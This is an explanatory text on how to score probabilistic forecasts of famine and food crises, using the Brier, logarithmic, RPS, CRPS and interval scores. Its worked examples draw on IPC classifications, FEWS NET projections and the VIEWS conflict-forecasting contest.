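Excluding Nigeria, the total is at least 18 areas in five emergencies. The IPC's *Major food and nutrition crisis persists as conflict enters fourth year* (2026) covers 195 areas of Sudan and classifies none in Famine for February to May 2026. El Fasher and Kadugli had improved largely because the people who had been starving there had moved elsewhere. allAfrica's *El Niño Adds New Hunger Hotspots* (2026) reports that in late November the UN agencies identified a risk of famine in parts of Sudan and South Sudan.

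Machefer and colleagues' dataset has 5,508 district-level units. Counting each unit once a year from 2011 to 2025 would give about 83,000 cases, and 18 Famines in 83,000 cases is a rate of about one in 4,600. The true rate could easily be several times higher or lower, because many districts go years without a classification and several of the 18 areas are camps or parts of districts.

Even Phase 4 is rare enough to cause problems. *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning* tried to forecast Phase 3 or worse, Phase 4 or worse, and moves into crisis. In half of the test windows, fewer than 5 percent of cases were positive for the last two. Only the forecasts of Phase 3 or worse performed satisfactorily, so the paper dropped the others.

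Projections of Famine are more common than confirmed Famines. The IPC fact sheet mentions projections for Yemen in 2018, Somalia in 2022 and Palestine in 2024, and none of the three is on its list of Famines confirmed by October 2024. In December 2024 the IPC projected Famine by May 2025 in five more areas of North Darfur. FAO and WFP's account of 2025 includes a Famine in only one of them, El Fasher, in September. An evaluator can't count every unconfirmed projection as an error, because some areas had too little data to classify.

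### A thousand cases and five Famines

Suppose an evaluator collects 1,000 cases, and five of them turn out to be Famine. This base rate of 0.5 percent is more than twenty times the rough worldwide figure, but a forecaster who covers only the worst-affected countries might see it. One forecasting system gives 20 of the cases a 20 percent chance of Famine, and Famine occurs in four of them. It gives the other 980 a 0.1 percent chance, and Famine occurs in one.

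| Forecast | Brier score | Skill against 0.5% everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | 0.00500 | −0.005 |
| 0.5% everywhere | 0.00498 | 0 |
| 20% for the 20 areas, 0.1% for the rest | 0.00420 | 0.16 |
| 50% for the same 20 areas, 0.1% for the rest | 0.00600 | −0.21 |
| 100% for the same 20 areas, 0.1% for the rest | 0.01700 | −2.42 |

A forecaster who knows nothing and always says "never" can get a Brier score of 0.005, which looks excellent. The system's score is only 0.0008 lower, although it found four of the five Famines in 2 percent of the areas and its probabilities are almost perfectly calibrated. A skill of 0.16 is therefore a good result here, though anyone used to the 0.5 that weather forecasts or pooled crisis forecasts can reach would probably dismiss it.

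The forecasts in the last two rows identify the same 20 areas as the system, but with exaggerated probabilities. Both score worse than "never" because 16 of the 20 areas have no Famine, and each of those 16 adds a large squared error.

In effect, 21 of the 1,000 areas determine these scores. The system's squared errors add up to 4.20. The 20 high-risk areas contribute 3.20, the one missed Famine contributes 1.00, and the remaining 979 areas together contribute 0.001.

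One decision by the Famine Review Committee can then change the result. If the committee rejects one of the four Famines that the system warned of, the skill falls from 0.16 to 0.10, even though the Brier score improves from 0.0042 to 0.0036 because there is one fewer Famine to be wrong about. If the committee rejects the Famine that the system missed, the skill rises to 0.20. Chance also makes the average score uncertain, even when nobody disputes a classification.

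### One question about Yemen

Forecasting platforms usually ask about one place and one deadline. Good Judgment Open's *Will the UN declare that a famine exists* (2025) asked whether the UN would declare a famine in any part of Yemen before 1 January 2026. The question opened on 7 March 2025, and 48 people made 124 forecasts. The final crowd forecast was 11 percent, and the question closed as "No".

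The crowd's Brier score is 0.11² = 0.0121 (0.0242 on Brier's own scale), far better than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 percent, but it gives little evidence about whether 11 percent was a good estimate. A "No" had a probability of 0.89 if the true chance was 11 percent and 0.99 if it was 1 percent, so the outcome favours 1 percent by a factor of only 1.1. A "No" would have been unsurprising even if the true chance had been 30 percent.

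Comparing the crowd with a reference doesn't help much either. The IPC has never confirmed a Famine in Yemen, so a forecast based on the country's past frequency would be zero, which gets a perfect score on this question. The five most accurate forecasters on the page have nearly the same relative scores, which compare each forecaster with the rest of the crowd. The scores are within 0.0003 of each other, so all five probably gave forecasts close to zero. When a single question resolves "No", the lowest forecast scores best, whether or not the person who made it knew anything about Yemen.

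The 11 percent is also hard to interpret as a forecast. In the last days of December, the probability of a declaration before 1 January must have been almost zero. Since the average participant made fewer than three forecasts in ten months, many of the forecasts in the final figure were probably out of date. To grade the crowd's foresight, an evaluator would score its forecast on fixed dates, such as three and six months before the deadline.

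The event was also narrower than famine conditions, because the rules excluded reports of them without a UN declaration. FAO and WFP count about 41,200 people in Yemen in Catastrophe (Phase 5) in 2025, in pockets of a few districts. The outcome of 0 is correct under the question's rules, but it does not rule out that people were starving.

The score can be one entry in a long record of forecasts. If the platform asked similar questions about many countries over many years, an evaluator could check whether events it forecast at 11 percent happened about 11 percent of the time.

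### Telling 1 percent from 0.01 percent

The Brier score barely distinguishes between small probabilities. The usual alternative is the logarithmic score, which is −ln(p) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. Like the Brier score, it is strictly proper, and lower is better. Here are the two scores for a forecast of 1 percent and a forecast of 0.01 percent:

| | Brier, 1% | Brier, 0.01% | Logarithmic, 1% | Logarithmic, 0.01% |
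|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famine happens | 0.9801 | 0.9998 | 4.61 | 9.21 |
| No Famine | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 | 0.0101 | 0.0001 |
| Expected score if the true chance is 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0100 | 0.056 | 0.092 |

A forecaster who says 0.01 percent when the true probability is 1 percent has understated the danger a hundredfold. Compared with a correct forecast, the expected Brier score is only 1 percent worse, because its penalty depends on the difference between the two probabilities. It penalizes confusing 0.01 percent with 1 percent about as much as confusing 50 percent with 51. The expected logarithmic score is 65 percent worse because it is sensitive to the ratio of the probabilities.

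On the 1,000 cases, the system's skill against the 0.5 percent forecast is 0.43 by the logarithmic score and 0.16 by the Brier score. If the system had given the 980 quiet areas, one of which had a Famine, a probability of 0.01 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the Brier score would still be 0.0042, but the logarithmic skill would fall to 0.39. If it had given those areas a probability of zero, the Brier score would again be 0.0042, but the logarithmic score would be infinite.

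The argument for the logarithmic score is that differences between small probabilities matter when the loss is enormous. An agency deciding which of several hundred districts should get a nutrition survey needs to know whether the chance of Famine is one in 100 or one in 10,000, and a score that ignores the difference gives forecasters no reason to distinguish the two.

With the logarithmic score, one case can dominate the total. The single missed Famine accounts for 39 percent of the system's total logarithmic penalty, compared with 24 percent of its total squared error. This is a serious drawback when the outcome is a committee's judgement on incomplete data. If the committee mistakenly classified Famine in an area where the forecaster had sensibly said 0.01 percent, the penalty would be 9.2, more than half the system's total over all 1,000 cases. Evaluators often avoid infinite scores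 by raising any forecast below a floor, such as 0.1 percent, to that floor. The score then stops distinguishing between probabilities below the floor, which removes part of the reason for using it.

Publishing both scores seems sensible. The Brier score is less sensitive to a disputed classification, and a large gap between the two skill scores is a reason to check how the forecaster handled the low-risk areas.

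### The forecaster's dilemma

After a famine, journalists and parliaments naturally ask who predicted it. This is a bad test of forecasters for the same reason that it was a mistake to score only the districts that entered crisis. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017) study the general problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. When evaluators look only at cases where an extreme event happened, a forecaster who sounds the alarm every time looks better than an honest one.

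If forecasts are scored only when Famine happens, a forecaster who believes the chance is q and forecasts p has an expected penalty of q(1 − p)², which is smallest at p = 1 whatever q is. On the five Famines among the 1,000 cases, the system has a Brier score of 0.71, while someone who forecast Famine with certainty in every area has a perfect 0. Over all 1,000 cases, that person's score is 0.995, almost the worst possible score of 1.

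Lerch and colleagues show, with simulations and with forecasts of US inflation and economic growth, that scoring forecasts only on the cases where an extreme event occurred is bound to discredit skilful forecasters when the event is hard to predict. An event is hard to predict in this sense when an honest forecaster rarely gives it a probability above 20 or 30 percent.

Reviewing only the warnings creates the opposite incentive. If a donor reviews each warning that wasn't followed by Famine but not the Famines that nobody warned of, the safest course for an analyst is to issue no warnings.

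The dilemma also arises, less obviously, when forecasts are tested on lists of famous cases. World Peace Foundation's table has 21 entries, of which six are Famine and the others are risks, projections or populations in Phase 5. That gives a base rate of 29 percent instead of one in several thousand. Almost every entry is there because the situation was already bad enough for the Famine Review Committee to examine it. The table omits every place where a forecaster warned of Famine and the danger passed before any review, so a system that raised hundreds of false alarms elsewhere could still score well on it.

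As with the districts that changed, the remedy is to select cases by something known on the day of the forecast, such as a current Phase 4 classification. For forecasts of a quantity, Lerch and colleagues recommend keeping every case and weighting extreme thresholds more heavily, which the CRPS allows.

### Measures designed for rare events

Meteorologists faced the same difficulty with tornadoes and developed measures that ignore the many correct forecasts of "nothing will happen". These measures need yes-or-no warnings, so suppose an agency treats the system's 20 high-risk areas as warnings, which gives 4 hits, 16 false alarms and 1 miss. A more cautious forecaster warns of Famine in 200 areas, which gives 5 hits, 195 false alarms and no misses.

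| Measure | 20 warnings, 4 hits | 200 warnings, 5 hits |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate: share of Famines with a warning | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Share of warnings that came true | 0.20 | 0.025 |
| Critical success index: hits ÷ (hits + misses + false alarms) | 0.19 | 0.025 |
| Peirce skill score: hit rate − false-alarm rate | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Extremal dependence index | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The false-alarm rate, the share of areas without Famine that had a warning, is 1.6 percent for the first forecaster and 19.6 percent for the second. Because so many areas had no Famine, even 195 false alarms give a fairly low rate, and the second forecaster gets a slightly higher Peirce score although only one in forty of their warnings came true.

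The critical success index ranks the two the other way round, but it shrinks towards zero as the event becomes rarer, whatever the quality of the forecasts. Ferro and Stephenson proposed the extremal dependence index in 2011 to avoid this. It is (ln F − ln H) ÷ (ln F + ln H), where H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. It doesn't depend on the base rate, so an evaluator can compare forecasts of Phase 4 with forecasts of Famine. But a forecaster who misses no events gets a perfect score of 1 as long as at least one area where the event did not occur had no warning.

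All of these measures ignore the exact probabilities. If the agency acts at 20 percent, forecasts of 21 percent and 99 percent produce the same warning. A forecaster graded on hit rates and false-alarm rates has no reason to state the probability they believe, only to choose one on the right side of the threshold.

Machine-learning researchers often use the area under the precision–recall curve (PR-AUC) instead. Precision is the share of warnings that come true, and recall is the hit rate. The curve plots both at every warning threshold, so nobody has to choose one. A forecast without skill has an area equal to the base rate, which is a sensible baseline for rare events.

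That floor makes PR-AUC hard to compare across places. In the causal machine-learning study, the rank correlation between a country's PR-AUC and its share of crises was above 0.92 on the IPC/CH record and 0.56 on the FEWS NET record. Nigeria had a PR-AUC of 0.429 despite having more than 11,000 IPC/CH test cases, while Yemen, South Sudan and Haiti were close to perfect. PR-AUC also depends only on the order of the forecasts. If the system divided all its probabilities by 100, its PR-AUC would stay the same, but the probabilities would be too low for any agency to act on.

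Such measures are useful beside a proper score, because they show plainly how many Famines a forecaster missed. They shouldn't replace it.

### What a score is worth to an agency that has to act

Suppose an agency must decide whether to send aid to one area, and that the aid costs C and would avert a loss of L if a Famine is coming. Sending it is worthwhile on average when p × L is greater than C, which means the forecast probability p must be greater than C ÷ L. This ratio is the agency's action threshold, c. An agency that would spend $2 million to avert a loss it values at $10 million has a threshold of 20 percent.

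We measure losses in units of L and compare the agency with one that knew the outcome in advance. If the agency sends aid and there is no Famine, it has wasted c. If it sends no aid and the Famine comes, it has lost 1 − c, which is the loss minus the money it saved.

The Brier score adds up these losses over every possible threshold. If there is no Famine, all agencies with thresholds below p have wasted their aid, and the total is ∫₀ᵖ c dc = p² ÷ 2. If there is a Famine, all agencies with thresholds above p have held back, and the total is ∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − p)² ÷ 2. In both cases

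(p − y)² = 2 × ∫₀¹ (loss of an agency with threshold c) dc

The Brier score is therefore twice the average loss across agencies whose thresholds for acting are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Half of these agencies wouldn't act on a 50 percent chance of Famine. An agency with a 50 percent threshold values the averted loss at only twice the cost of the aid, which is implausibly low for mass death, so most of the thresholds that count in the score are probably higher than any a relief agency would choose.

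The logarithmic score adds up the same losses but weights each threshold c by 1 ÷ (c(1 − c)). The weight is about 25 times as large at 1 percent as at 50 percent, so this score separates small probabilities sharply.

Two forecasts with the same Brier score can therefore be worth different amounts to the same agency. The system from the 1,000 cases casts its net widely, with 20 areas at 20 percent. A narrower forecast puts only five areas at 40 percent, two of which have a Famine, and gives the other 995 a 0.3 percent chance, with three Famines among them. Both forecasts have a Brier score of 0.0042 and a skill of 0.16. The total losses over the 1,000 areas are:

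| Agency's action threshold | Wide forecast | Narrow forecast | Never sending aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.15 | 3.00 | 4.95 |
| 5% | 1.75 | 3.00 | 4.75 |
| 10% | 2.50 | 3.00 | 4.50 |
| 20% | 4.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 30% | 3.50 | 3.00 | 3.50 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

An agency that releases aid at 20 percent does no better with the wide forecast than by never sending aid. It sends aid to 20 areas, and the 16 wasted shipments add 3.2 to its loss, exactly as much as it saves in the four areas that need help. With the narrow forecast, the agency wastes three shipments and misses three Famines, for a loss of 3.00, which is a quarter less than if it never sent aid. At a threshold of 5 percent, the wide forecast is better, with a loss little more than half that of the narrow one.

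Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2016), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, recommend plotting the average of these losses per case against the threshold, with one curve for each forecast. They call the plot a Murphy diagram, after the meteorologist who split the Brier score into three parts. The area under a curve is half the Brier score. If one forecast's curve is lower at every threshold, that forecast is better under every proper score. Here the curves cross at about 13 percent, so the ranking depends on the score. The forecasts tie on the Brier score, but the wide forecast does better on the logarithmic score, with a total penalty of 17.9 against 23.8.

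An agency's threshold can rise when its budget shrinks or its aid becomes less effective. *UN warns famine risks rising as hunger hotspots increase* (Schoenthaler, 2026) cites an FAO official's figure that the five countries at greatest risk received two-thirds less aid in 2025 than in 2022. An agency with a third of its former budget has to keep its money for the most likely cases. In practice this raises its threshold, perhaps from a range where the wide forecast is better to one where the narrow forecast is better. If aid averts only half of the loss rather than all of it, an agency that would have acted at a probability of 10 percent should wait for 20 percent.

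An evaluator who knows roughly where the users' thresholds lie can average the losses over that range alone. For thresholds between 1 and 20 percent, the average loss is 2.6 for the wide forecast, 3.0 for the narrow one and 4.5 for never sending aid, so the two forecasts have skill of 0.42 and 0.33 against "never". This restricted score is still proper, because the honest probability gives the lowest expected loss at each threshold. It treats forecasts of 30 and 90 percent alike, since every agency in the range would act on both. The evaluator has to choose the range before the outcomes are known, or the choice of thresholds will determine which forecaster wins.

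## How does the CRPS grade a forecast of severity or of numbers of people?

The Brier score grades forecasts of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a district will be in Phase 3 or worse. Relief agencies also need to know how severe a crisis will be and how many people it will affect. The ranked probability score (RPS) extends the Brier score to ordered categories such as the IPC phases, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends it to quantities such as the number of people in need.

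### A forecast of all five phases

Suppose a forecaster gives a district a 90 percent chance of Phase 2 or worse, a 60 percent chance of Phase 3 or worse, a 20 percent chance of Phase 4 or worse and a 2 percent chance of Famine (Phase 5). These figures imply a 10 percent chance of Phase 1, 30 percent of Phase 2, 40 percent of Phase 3, 18 percent of Phase 4 and 2 percent of Phase 5. The ranked probability score (RPS) is the sum of the Brier scores at the four thresholds.

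| Threshold | Forecast | Squared error if Phase 3 occurs | Squared error if Phase 4 occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 2 or worse | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Phase 3 or worse | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Phase 4 or worse | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Phase 5 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| RPS | | 0.21 | 0.81 |

The same forecast would score 0.41 if Phase 2 occurred, 1.21 for Phase 1 and 1.77 for Famine. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 4. Some analysts divide the sum by the number of thresholds, which turns 0.81 into 0.20 but leaves every ranking the same. Forecasters get the best expected RPS by reporting honest probabilities, because these give the best expected Brier score at each threshold. If a forecaster treats the phases as the numbers 1 to 5, the CRPS equals the RPS, and *CERES* plans to adopt this version.

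The skill score is calculated as before. If the district's past frequencies for the four thresholds are 70, 35, 10 and 1 percent, climatology has an RPS of 0.52 when Phase 3 occurs and 1.32 when Phase 4 occurs. The forecaster's skill is 0.60 for Phase 3 and 0.39 for Phase 4.

Meteorologists use this skill score routinely. The European weather centre ECMWF runs a contest for machine-learning forecasts of temperature, pressure and rainfall three and four weeks ahead. ECMWF's *The AI Weather Quest* explains that entrants submit probabilities for quintiles, five ordered categories that each cover a fifth of the past record. Climatology therefore gives each category a 20 percent chance. According to ECMWF's *DJF Awards presentation* (2026), only 7 of the 18 teams eligible for the overall ranking beat climatology between December 2025 and February 2026.

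### Unequal steps between phases

Unlike quintiles, which are equally common by design, the IPC phases differ in frequency, and the steps between them represent different increases in human harm. The plain RPS gives the step from Phase 1 to Phase 2 the same weight as the step from Phase 4 (Emergency) to Phase 5 (Famine). Yet the indicative death rate is the same in Phases 1 and 2, while its lower limit doubles from Phase 3 to Phase 4 and again from Phase 4 to Phase 5.

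An evaluator can weight the thresholds to reflect this. Weights of 0, 1, 2 and 4 follow the death rates and change the district's score to 0.24 if Phase 3 occurs and 1.44 if Phase 4 does. The weighted score stays proper if the evaluator fixes the weights in advance. The weights are a judgement about how much worse one phase is than another, and no statistical test can supply them. An agency that mainly protects livelihoods might reasonably give Phase 3 more weight than the death rates suggest.

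### Should a near miss earn credit?

Suppose two forecasters each give Phase 4 a 20 percent chance and Phase 4 occurs. The first puts the other 80 percent on Phase 3 and the second puts it on Phase 1. The first has an RPS of 0.64 and the second has an RPS of 1.92, because Phase 3 is closer to what happened. The logarithmic score is 1.61 for both, since it depends only on the probability of the phase that occurred.

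Conflict researchers had to choose between these approaches when they designed a forecasting contest run by VIEWS, a project that issues early warnings of political violence. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) uses the terms "nearness" and "focus" for the two qualities. The case for focus is that forecasters should be judged only on the probability they gave to what happened. A score that counts distance can give a better grade to a forecaster who gave the true outcome a lower probability.

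For example, suppose Phase 3 occurs. Forecaster A gave it a 40 percent chance and Phase 1 the other 60. Forecaster B gave Phase 3 a 20 percent chance and Phases 2 and 4 40 percent each. B has the better RPS, 0.32 against 0.72, although A gave the true phase twice the probability. A has the better logarithmic score. A also does better on Brier's original score, 0.72 against 0.96, which adds up the squared errors over the phases and ignores their order.

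The RPS ranking seems better for food crises, because agencies act on thresholds such as "Phase 3 or worse", and B gave that event a 60 percent chance while A gave it 40. A's forecast was better only at the threshold between Phases 3 and 4, where B's 40 percent chance of an Emergency was a false alarm. Focus matters more when the exact category triggers something, as a classification of Famine does.

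The contest used the CRPS as its main score and a logarithmic score as a secondary one. The entries were random draws from a model, so any value the model had never drawn would have had a probability of zero and, if it occurred, an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score. The organisers therefore sorted the values into 11 bins, from "0" to "1,001 or more", and added one imaginary draw to each.

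The CRPS gives credit for near misses only in the size of the number, although Hegre and colleagues would also like to reward a forecast of violence 100 kilometres from where it occurs over one that is 1,000 kilometres off. In famine forecasting, this means that predicting an Emergency in one district when it strikes the next one counts as two full errors, and so does predicting it one season too early.

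### From phases to numbers of people

Suppose a forecaster thinks that 4, 5 or 7 million people in a country will be in Phase 3 or worse, with a one-in-three chance of each, and the figure turns out to be 6 million. This forecast answers a whole series of yes-or-no questions: whether the number will be 4.1 million or lower, 4.2 million or lower, and so on. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold x:

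CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − O(x))² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the number will be x or lower, and O(x) is 1 if the observed number is x or lower and 0 if it isn't. In the example, both functions are constant over long stretches, so the integral is a short sum.

| Thresholds (millions) | F(x) | O(x) | Squared gap × width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 to 5 | ⅓ | 0 | 0.11 |
| 5 to 6 | ⅔ | 0 | 0.44 |
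| 6 to 7 | ⅔ | 1 | 0.11 |
| Above 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| CRPS | | | 0.67 |

The score is 0.67 million people. Unlike the Brier score, the CRPS has the units of the forecast quantity, and its size depends on how large that quantity is.

An equivalent formula needs no integral:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, y is the observed number and E means the average. The first term is the average distance from the scenarios to the outcome, (2 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3 = 1.33 million. The second is half the average distance between two scenarios. The distances for all nine pairs, including each scenario paired with itself, add up to 12 million, so the average is 1.33 million and half of that is 0.67 million. The difference between the two terms is again 0.67 million.

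The second term reduces the penalty for forecasters who admit uncertainty. Vagueness alone doesn't improve the score, because spreading the scenarios out also increases the first term.

### The correction for few scenarios

Many models produce a forecast by running a simulation a limited number of times. Three runs only roughly approximate the results of thousands, and pairing each run with itself makes the runs look closer together than they are. The usual correction leaves out the self-pairs and divides the sum of the distances by six instead of nine. The average distance between scenarios is then 2 million, half of that is 1 million, and the corrected CRPS is 1.33 − 1 = 0.33 million.

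On average, the uncorrected score is higher by E|X − X′| ÷ 2M, where M is the number of runs. If runs differ by 2 million on average, that is 0.33 million with three runs, 0.07 million with 15 and 0.001 million with 1,000. The VIEWS contest accepted between 15 and 1,000 draws per forecast, so an entrant who sent 15 could expect a slightly worse score.

Which version to use depends on what the evaluator wants to grade. *Improved rainfall forecasts in daily use over East Africa* (2025) keeps the uncorrected score because users care about the forecasts a system can produce in time for an advisory. The corrected version is better for comparing two models that would eventually run with the same number of simulations.

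The correction is unsuitable for scenarios chosen by an analyst. With three scenarios and an outcome anywhere between the lowest and the highest, the corrected score is one-third of the distance between the outcome and the middle scenario, so the outer two have no effect. An analyst could therefore make the extremes absurd without worsening the score. Scenarios of 1, 5 and 20 million would also score 0.33 million here, compared with 2.44 million without the correction.

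### Forecasts that give only one number

If a forecast is a single number, every draw from it is the same, so the second term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error. A forecaster who had said only "5 million" would have scored 1 million, compared with 0.67 million for the three scenarios. If the outcome had been 5 million, the single number would have scored 0 and the scenarios 0.33 million. If the three outcomes are equally likely, the scenarios average 0.67 million and the single number 1 million.

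Absolute error is a legitimate way to grade a single-number forecast, although it is a bad score for probabilities of yes-or-no events, as explained in the Brier section. The number that minimizes expected absolute error is the median, the value with an even chance of being exceeded. In a place with a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe and a 90 percent chance of none, the median is zero, so a forecaster who may state only one number has no way to express the danger.

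Published forecasts of hunger often have this form. *On the forecastability of food insecurity* (Foini, Tizzoni and colleagues, 2023) uses daily phone surveys to forecast the share of people with insufficient food consumption in the provinces of six countries, up to 30 days ahead. It compares the model with a baseline that repeats the last measured value. At 30 days, the model had an R² of 0.72 in Yemen, against 0.65 for the baseline, and 0.47 in Syria, against 0.31. The model's skill in squared error relative to the baseline was therefore 0.20 in Yemen and 0.23 in Syria. In Burkina Faso, Cameroon, Mali and Nigeria, which had less than half as much training data as Yemen, the model did worse than the baseline at every lead time.

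Walz and colleagues' EasyUQ method converts single-number forecasts from any model into distributions after they are issued. It uses past forecasts and their outcomes to estimate how far outcomes tend to fall from a given forecast. Its distributions contain only values that occurred in the training data, so they give no probability to hunger worse than any in those data.

### Skill against past values

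The CRPS skill score is one minus the ratio of the forecast's average CRPS to the reference's. The natural reference is the distribution of past values, treated as equally likely scenarios. Suppose the country had 3, 4, 4, 5 and 7 million people in Phase 3 or worse at the same season in the last five years. If the outcome is 6 million, those five scenarios have a CRPS of 1.08 million, so the forecaster's CRPS of 0.67 million gives a skill score of 1 − 0.67 ÷ 1.08 = 0.38. The choice of past period matters as much as it did for the Brier skill score.

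FEWS NET's monthly briefs use a simpler comparison. The *Food Assistance Outlook Brief June 2026* (2026) labels the number of people who will need food assistance in each country in December as "higher", "similar" or "lower" than a year earlier and than the five-year average. In the invented country, that average is 4.6 million. Used as a single-number forecast, it has a CRPS of 1.4 million, and the forecaster's skill against it is 0.52. The same five years are therefore easier to beat as an average than as a distribution.

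An average also hides exceptional years by blending them with ordinary ones. FEWS NET's *Food Assistance Outlook Brief May 2026* (2026) projects that needs in Kenya will be below the five-year average in November, and explains that this average reflects record needs during the 2020–2023 drought. A distribution of past values would keep the drought years as separate, high scenarios without raising the values for ordinary years.

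### FEWS NET's ranges and the interval score

The June brief projects that between 115 and 125 million people will need food assistance in December 2026 across the countries FEWS NET covers. It gives ranges of 20.0–20.99 million for Sudan, 17.0–17.99 million for the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 500,000–749,999 for Burundi. It gives no probability that the true figure will fall within any of these ranges.

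FEWS NET's ranges look like rounding rather than estimates of uncertainty. Every country range from 5 million upwards is a million wide, those between 1 and 5 million are half a million wide, and most of the smaller ones are a quarter of a million wide. Sudan's range is 5 percent of the projected figure and Burundi's is 40 percent, but Sudan's needs are unlikely to be easier to predict. FEWS NET also uses the same widths for current needs, which it estimated at 21.0–21.99 million in Sudan in June.

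Its estimates of current need can change by more than that in a month. Between the May and June briefs, Nigeria's rose from 14.0–14.99 to 16.0–16.99 million and Afghanistan's fell from 8.0–8.99 to 6.0–6.99 million. Some of this change is seasonal and therefore predictable, but a range one million wide can hardly be a 90 percent interval for a country of that size half a year ahead.

To make its ranges scoreable, FEWS NET would have to attach a probability to each, for example "an 80 percent chance that the figure will be between 18 and 24 million". It would also have to name the later figure to score the forecast against. FEWS NET's number includes people who would be in Crisis without aid, and the IPC estimates need differently, so an IPC count can't serve as the outcome. FEWS NET's own estimate for December could, if it published the exact figure or a rule for turning the range into one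 number, such as taking the midpoint.

The interval score grades such a forecast. For an interval from L to U that leaves a share a of the probability outside, the score is the width U − L, plus 2 ÷ a times the distance by which the outcome misses the interval. For an 80 percent interval, a is 0.2 and the multiplier is 10. These are the scores in millions of people for two possible forecasts for Sudan:

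| 80 percent interval | Outcome 20.5 million | Outcome 22 million |
|---|---|---|
| 20–21 million | 1 | 11 |
| 18–24 million | 6 | 6 |

Because of the multiplier, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the interval they believe. Raising the upper end by 100,000 people always adds 100,000 to the score, but it reduces the penalty for a miss by a million whenever the outcome lies above the new end. Raising it therefore improves the expected score as long as the chance of an outcome above it is more than 10 percent, so an honest forecaster sets the upper end where that chance is 10 percent. The same reasoning applies to the lower end.

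An interval score ignores where inside the interval the forecaster thought the figure would be. Publishing a median and several intervals fixes this. Suppose the median is 20.5 million, the 50 percent interval is 19.5–22 million, the 80 percent interval is 18–24 million and the outcome is 21.5 million. The evaluator multiplies each interval score by a ÷ 2, which gives 0.25 × 2.5 and 0.1 × 6, and adds half the median's error, 0.5. Dividing the total, 1.725, by the number of intervals plus a half gives 0.69 million. This weighted interval score approximates the CRPS, more closely as the forecaster adds intervals. An agency that published just five numbers per country could therefore have its forecasts graded by something close to the CRPS.

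An evaluator could still grade past ranges in the same way as phase projections without probabilities. They would record how often the later estimate fell inside the earlier range, and how far outside it fell otherwise, then apply those frequencies to new ranges.

### Large countries dominate the average

For forecasts of numbers of people, the CRPS is measured in people, so an average over countries mostly reflects the largest crises. Sudan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Nigeria and Yemen account for about 57 percent of FEWS NET's projected need for December, based on the midpoints of the ranges for its 26 countries. Very poor forecasts for Burundi and Honduras would have little effect on the average.

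Two remedies are to score the share of the population in need, or its logarithm. Here are the errors of two single-number forecasts on each scale:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 50 million | 10 million |
| People in need | 20 million | 0.6 million |
| Forecast | 21 million | 0.9 million |
| Error in people | 1 million | 0.3 million |
| Error in share of population | 2 points | 3 points |
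| Error in natural logarithm | 0.05 | 0.41 |

The forecast for country A is worse on the first scale and better on the other two. An agency buying food needs the first, because an error of a million people means a million rations too many or too few wherever it occurs. The second suits comparisons of how badly each society is affected, and the third treats a 50 percent overestimate as equally serious in a small crisis and a large one. The CRPS is proper on all three scales if the evaluator converts both the forecast and the outcome before calculating it.

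Zero has no logarithm, so scoring the logarithm of the number of people in need fails where nobody is in need. The common fix is to add 1 to every number. A forecast of 10,000 people when the outcome was zero then has an error of 9.2, thirteen times the error of forecasting 10 million when the outcome was 20 million. If the evaluator adds 100,000 instead, the errors are 0.10 and 0.69. VIEWS scored logarithms in an earlier contest but dropped them for the 2023/24 one, partly because adding 1 is arbitrary and most of its cases were zeros. Scoring the share of the population in need, without logarithms, avoids the problem.

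### Many zeros: the VIEWS contest

Zeros are also common in forecasts of extreme hunger, since most districts never have anyone in Phase 5. The VIEWS contest was a large test of the CRPS on data with many zeros. Thirteen teams forecast the monthly number of deaths in armed conflicts involving a state, either for every country in the world or for grid cells about 55 kilometres wide in Africa and the Middle East. They forecast each year from 2018 to 2023 using only data up to the previous October, and also forecast July 2024 to June 2025, which was still in the future. About 87 percent of country-months and 99 percent of cell-months had no such deaths.

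The organisers scored several simple references on 2018–2023. The average CRPS, in deaths per case, was:

| Reference forecast | Countries | Grid cells |
|---|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 56.84 | 0.45 |
| The latest month continues | 158.16 | 2.15 |
| The last 12 months, as equally likely scenarios | 49.36 | 0.51 |
| The last 12 months, including neighbouring cells | – | 0.45 |

For countries, a forecast based on the last 12 months had a skill of 0.13 against a forecast of no deaths. Persistence was far worse than both, mainly because of 2023. The last data before that year were from October 2022, just before a truce in Ethiopia's Tigray war, and a forecast that this violence would continue had a CRPS of 679 for 2023. In 2018–2020, persistence was much better than a forecast of no deaths. For grid cells, a forecast of no deaths was about as good as any of the references.

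A model built from decision trees ranked first among all entries for grid cells in the live evaluation of 2024–25. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) reports its scores for the six earlier years:

| Year | CRPS of "no deaths" | CRPS of the tree model | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.144 | 0.130 | 0.10 |
| 2019 | 0.115 | 0.101 | 0.12 |
| 2020 | 0.132 | 0.118 | 0.11 |
| 2021 | 0.940 | 0.925 | 0.02 |
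| 2022 | 1.138 | 1.127 | 0.01 |
| 2023 | 0.224 | 0.215 | 0.04 |

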